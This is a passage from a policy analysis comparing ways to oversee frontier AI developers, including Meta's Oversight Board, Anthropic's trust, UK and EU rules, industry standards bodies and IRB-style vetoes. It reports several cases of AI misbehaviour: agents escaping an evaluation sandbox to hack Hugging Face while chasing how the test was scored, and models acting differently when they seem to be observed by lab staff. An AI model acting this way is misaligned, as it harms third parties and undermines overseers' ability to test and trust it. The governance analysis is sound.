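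By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta had adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part. That percentage does not show how important the adopted recommendations were, or how much of each Meta carried out. Critics have accused the board of avoiding controversial decisions, leaving its approach to content moderation unclear and measuring its success poorly.

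The board's binding rulings are a fair answer to the charge that it is only for show, because anyone can check whether Meta restored or removed a post. But these rulings cover only individual posts. The board can only recommend changes to Meta's wider policies and systems, and Meta must respond publicly but does not have to agree.

### A similar board for AI companies?

Two members of the Oversight Board, the law professor Kenji Yoshino and the lawyer Ronaldo Lemos, want AI companies to copy much of this design. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), they call for independent bodies that make specific decisions and publish their reasons. A company could not withdraw the body's funding or remove members without cause. The members would come from around the world and serve fixed, staggered terms. Some decisions would bind the company and others would be advice, but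 the company would have to respond publicly to both. The body would judge the company against standards that the company could not change for convenience, such as a charter or international human rights law.

Yoshino and Lemos recommend an institution much like their own, and the 75 percent figure comes from the board itself. They acknowledge that the board is "far from perfect" and that moderating posts differs from governing AI. But they argue that both raise the same problem of how to restrain a private company with great power over the public.

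Meta can restore a post it removed by mistake, but a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot get back the copies people have downloaded. To prevent harm that can't be undone, the board would have to act before release, like an IRB. It would also need inside information about the model, and the minimum requirements that Yoshino and Lemos list do not include a right to obtain it. Publishing the full reasons for its decisions could also be risky if they explained how someone might use the model to build a weapon.

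### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Yoshino and Lemos also assess an existing structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They call it "genuinely innovative" and note that directors chosen by the trust hold a majority on the company's board. But they object that the trust works in near-total secrecy. Anthropic has not published the agreement that governs it, trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders can overrule the trust through powers that few people understand.

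Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh shareholders' profits alongside a public mission and the interests of people the company materially affects, including, in principle, third parties. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors. The trust therefore influences the company mainly by choosing directors, who oversee its managers, while Meta's Oversight Board rules on particular cases.

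Anthropic says it designed the trust to help directors balance profit against public benefit when their decisions could have effects far beyond the company. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic, existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. A trustee who wants another year needs the other trustees' support, so the one-year terms may give the company less leverage than they seem to.

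The trust's majority was weaker in October 2026 than the number of seats suggests. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous author loops (2026), the trust could fill four of the seven board seats, but one of the four was vacant. If the three directors chosen by the trust disagreed with the other three, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then Amodei could break the tie.

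The same post supports the complaint about secrecy. Its author found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the proposed structure, a single special share would give the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the trust would still elect most of the board. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that the trust would run the company once enough founders had left. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one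 for AI safety.

Popular AI suggests that the arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns. But if Mowshowitz is right, the company's own founders and staff would hold the power to overrule the trust that is supposed to check their decisions.

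## Who should review a frontier model, and at what point?

If Anthropic's founders and staff can overrule the trust that should check them, a reviewer with firm authority may have to come from outside the company. In 2026, several people and public bodies called for outside review of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Much of the debate was about pre-deployment review, an assessment of a model's risks that the developer must finish before release. The proposals differ on who should review the models and whether the reviewer could refuse approval.

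### A law with the power to stop a release

*Guardrails for growth*, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's rules on AI safety. Officials have no legal right to examine a model, companies don't have to produce evidence of safety before release, and no public body can restrict or halt a model's deployment.

Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, has expert testers, but they depend on companies to cooperate. If they thought a model was dangerous and the developer disagreed, the developer could release it anyway. The committee's best argument is that such a dispute is about which risks society should accept, which is a decision for a government accountable to Parliament. Residents who can't individually refuse a risk can at least vote out the politicians who accepted it on their behalf.

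The chief objection is that Parliament might write the wrong tests into law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's approach, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may be stuck with rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The committee accepts part of this and wants regulation to become more flexible. It also admits that American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world. In practice, inspectors would still need a foreign company to let them in.

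On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham offered four principles as the start of a conversation, and they do not include a veto over release.

### A standards body that the industry pays for

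In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a different kind of reviewer, a US standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms under federal oversight. AI companies would probably provide most of its funding.

A model would count as frontier-class if it passed certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks, which a review body would keep updating. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body could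 also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

The best argument for this plan is practical. The industry can pay for the expensive experts and extensive computing power that testing on this scale requires, and a settled procedure would replace improvisation. In June 2026, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

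But a body funded by the industry may write standards that suit the industry, a conflict of interest that independent IRBs also face. Three policy experts made this their first objection in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, which Huxiu's *美国拟建新AI监管机构，五大难题待解，对中国有何启示？* (2026) summarises in Chinese. Axios reports that Hassabis wants independent members to hold a majority on the body's board. That would reduce the industry's influence over individual votes, but the body would still depend on the industry for its budget.

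The three experts would amend the plan rather than reject it. They would separate standard-setting from testing and supervise models continuously instead of certifying them once. They also want secure arrangements for classified information from the start, because tests of a frontier model may produce findings useful to intelligence agencies. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, is firmer about the limits of an industry body, arguing that it can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

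### Company safety teams and outside auditors

The White House has so far chosen a lighter arrangement, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

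The main attraction of having a company review its own models is speed. Congress doesn't have to pass a law, and the company's employees already have the access and knowledge that a new agency would need time to acquire.

Nobody has settled what a rigorous audit involves. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Krywko asked experts about a related proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, said auditors need access to people more than to documents, and warned that auditors with a desk and a company badge would make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary information, but not findings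 merely because they were unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, still expected decisions about redaction to be political and commercial.

The libertarian Cato Institute is more sympathetic to self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for Cato, Londono (2026) assesses the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary document from the White House and some of the leading companies. Londono considers the framework a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

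Amodei has also called for something stronger than auditors. According to Axios, he wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

### The rules already in force

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). Companies do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

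California's SB 53 relies on disclosure, and it doesn't make release depend on official approval either. Ziosi explains that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies can check their claims. One purpose is to gather evidence for later laws, and SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In November 2026 California put forward recommendations for state-set baseline standards, but these were not yet law, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

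OpenAI reviews its own models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says that it requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for its next step.

The table compares these arrangements, and Hassabis's proposal, with an IRB's review of a study that goes to the full board.

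| | IRB | European Commission | California's SB 53 | OpenAI's internal review | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Research on human subjects under the Common Rule | A general-purpose model that the Commission chooses to examine | A developer's work on frontier models | A model's move to staff use or release | A model that passes capability thresholds |
| When does it happen? | Before the study starts | When the Commission decides to act | As companies disclose information and officials check it | Before staff use and again before release | Up to 30 days before release |
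| What does the reviewer receive? | The protocol and consent form | Access to evaluate the model | The company's account of its risk management, with evidence | Evidence that the model is safe enough | The model itself |
| Who decides? | The board, which includes an outsider | The Commission | The company decides on release, and officials check its claims | OpenAI | The company at first, and later the standards body |
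| Can the reviewer refuse? | Yes, and university officials can't overrule it | It can restrict market access | No | OpenAI can hold a model back, but no outsider has a veto | Not at first, but later a failed test would bar the model from the US market |
| What follows approval? | Usually yearly review, with power to suspend the study | No approval stage, but the Commission keeps its powers | No approval stage, but officials can still check the company's claims | Another review before release, if the model has only reached staff | Work with the developer on serious flaws found after release |

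Only an IRB's review is both early and legally binding. No rule in force requires a company to get outside approval before it releases a model. OpenAI's first review comes early, but the company can change the procedure. The Commission has real power over the market, but it doesn't have to examine a model before release.

### Harm before release

A review just before release comes too late if the danger starts during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits on a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack. It concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

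The incident soon reached Parliament. On 4 September 2026, the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the British government in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

A review at release could not have protected Hugging Face, a third party, because the experiment itself did the harm. That makes the case closer to the proposed Zika trial than to the water-supply example. A committee that read the plan in advance, as an IRB does, could have asked what the agents could reach, who was watching them and how quickly someone could stop them.

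A reviewer might still have missed the weakness. But the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state sued that month, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state is right, a competent reviewer would have had a fair chance of foreseeing the attack too.

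The experiment that went wrong was a test for dangerous abilities, and a pre-deployment review needs such tests. Hassabis's standards body would run them on every frontier model, so someone would have to review that body's own experiments.

One early review would not be enough, because nobody knows before training exactly what a model will be able to do. A developer might need approval before a large training run, before hazardous tests, before staff use and before release. IRBs' continuing review is a partial precedent. Examining every small experiment would slow research for little benefit, so a committee would need to sort experiments by risk, as biosafety committees do.

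The Commons committee lists weak controls on training, containment and use inside companies as a separate gap. In a letter that Burnham later read to MPs, the AI Security Institute said that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development, according to Byrne's transcript. A model can therefore have large effects before any customer uses it, which is another reason to look at this stage.

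The EU's AI Act may not cover the testing of frontier models. By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts such testing outside the Act, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could keep a model off the market but could not regulate the experiment that harmed an outsider. The Common Rule has nearly the opposite gap, since it covers the experiment but not the long-range effects. The argument over the exemption may soon matter in practice, because Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

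### Can reviewers know enough?

Even a reviewer who is involved early and has legal powers must be able to judge the risk. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) shows how hard that is. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) was low.

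METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If a model is safe because it can't do much, a more capable successor may not be safe, so a favourable review of one model is weak evidence about the next.

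METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer who had read only the published report would have been too confident in that monitoring, which is a strong argument for the legal right of access that the Commons committee wants.

Publication is a separate problem. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about its use of AI. Such redactions make it harder for the public and legislators to check the company or its reviewer.

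A model can also respond to who is studying it, a problem that an IRB doesn't have with a drug. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer did, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

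Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is testing it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that no test before release can be conclusive.

IRBs also approve studies whose risks they can only estimate, and rely on monitoring to catch what they missed. A developer can do something similar by releasing a model to a few users first. Axios reports that in mid-2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners that the US government had vetted, then released it publicly after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. OpenAI did this partly to avoid a freeze like Anthropic's, but the same sequence would also suit a cautious reviewer.

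### What gives a veto its force?

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a March 2026 paper on military uses of AI, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues argue that ethics review fails without a veto, meaning formal authority to stop people from using or distributing research when there is a credible risk of harm. They cite IRBs as a precedent, along with nuclear inspections and export controls. An IRB decides before researchers have committed their resources, its decision binds them, and an institution without a working board can lose federal research money.

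Sahoo and colleagues concede that IRBs have no authority over harm to third parties or over how people use published findings. They are less cautious about the benefits, writing that IRBs have "demonstrably constrained research harms". Abuses like those at Tuskegee are now rare, but without the validated measure that GAO looked for, nobody can say how much the boards contributed to the improvement.

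The paper also has a formal model. It multiplies three numbers, each between 0 and 1, to get the share of harm that governance prevents:

share of harm prevented = documentation × enforceability × restraint

Documentation is the amount of ethics review and paperwork. Enforceability is how far anyone can make organisations follow the review's conclusions, and restraint is how far organisations hold back from harmful work. Without a veto, enforceability falls as responsibility spreads across more people or institutions. When six share responsibility, the paper's default settings give an enforceability of 0.95⁵ ÷ 6, or about 0.13. Competition also lowers restraint to 0.15. Even with full documentation, governance then prevents only about 2 percent of the harm.

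Sahoo and colleagues model a veto by setting enforceability to 1 and restraint to whatever level the veto requires. If that level is 0.8, governance prevents 80 percent of the harm. With the same restraint, an enforceability of 0.5 would lower that to 40 percent, and the original 0.13 would lower it to about 10 percent. The model therefore assumes full enforcement, which is the hardest thing to achieve in practice.

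Universities obey IRBs partly because they need federal grants. An AI company that raises its own money has no such grants to lose, but the threat of European fines and the loss of a large market is a plausible substitute. Penalties come too late once a model's weights are public, however, and the Commons committee asks for stronger safeguards before irreversible releases.

A body that can stop a model also needs rules for using that power. Sahoo and colleagues want thresholds set in advance, collective decisions and a right of appeal. Anthropic had no IRB-like procedure to rely on when the American government froze its models in June.

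A bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Bureau of AI asks what evidence would trigger a shutdown under such proposals, who would have the authority to act, and whether anyone has tested the procedure.

Sahoo and colleagues would also let the communities most exposed to harm block projects, and give them as much voting power as the technical experts. This would give third parties a say that they don't have under IRBs. The proposal could work for a surveillance system aimed at a known group, although someone would still have to decide who speaks for that group. It is harder to apply to an attack on a city's water supply, where everyone who drinks the water is at risk and the obvious representative is the government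 they elected.
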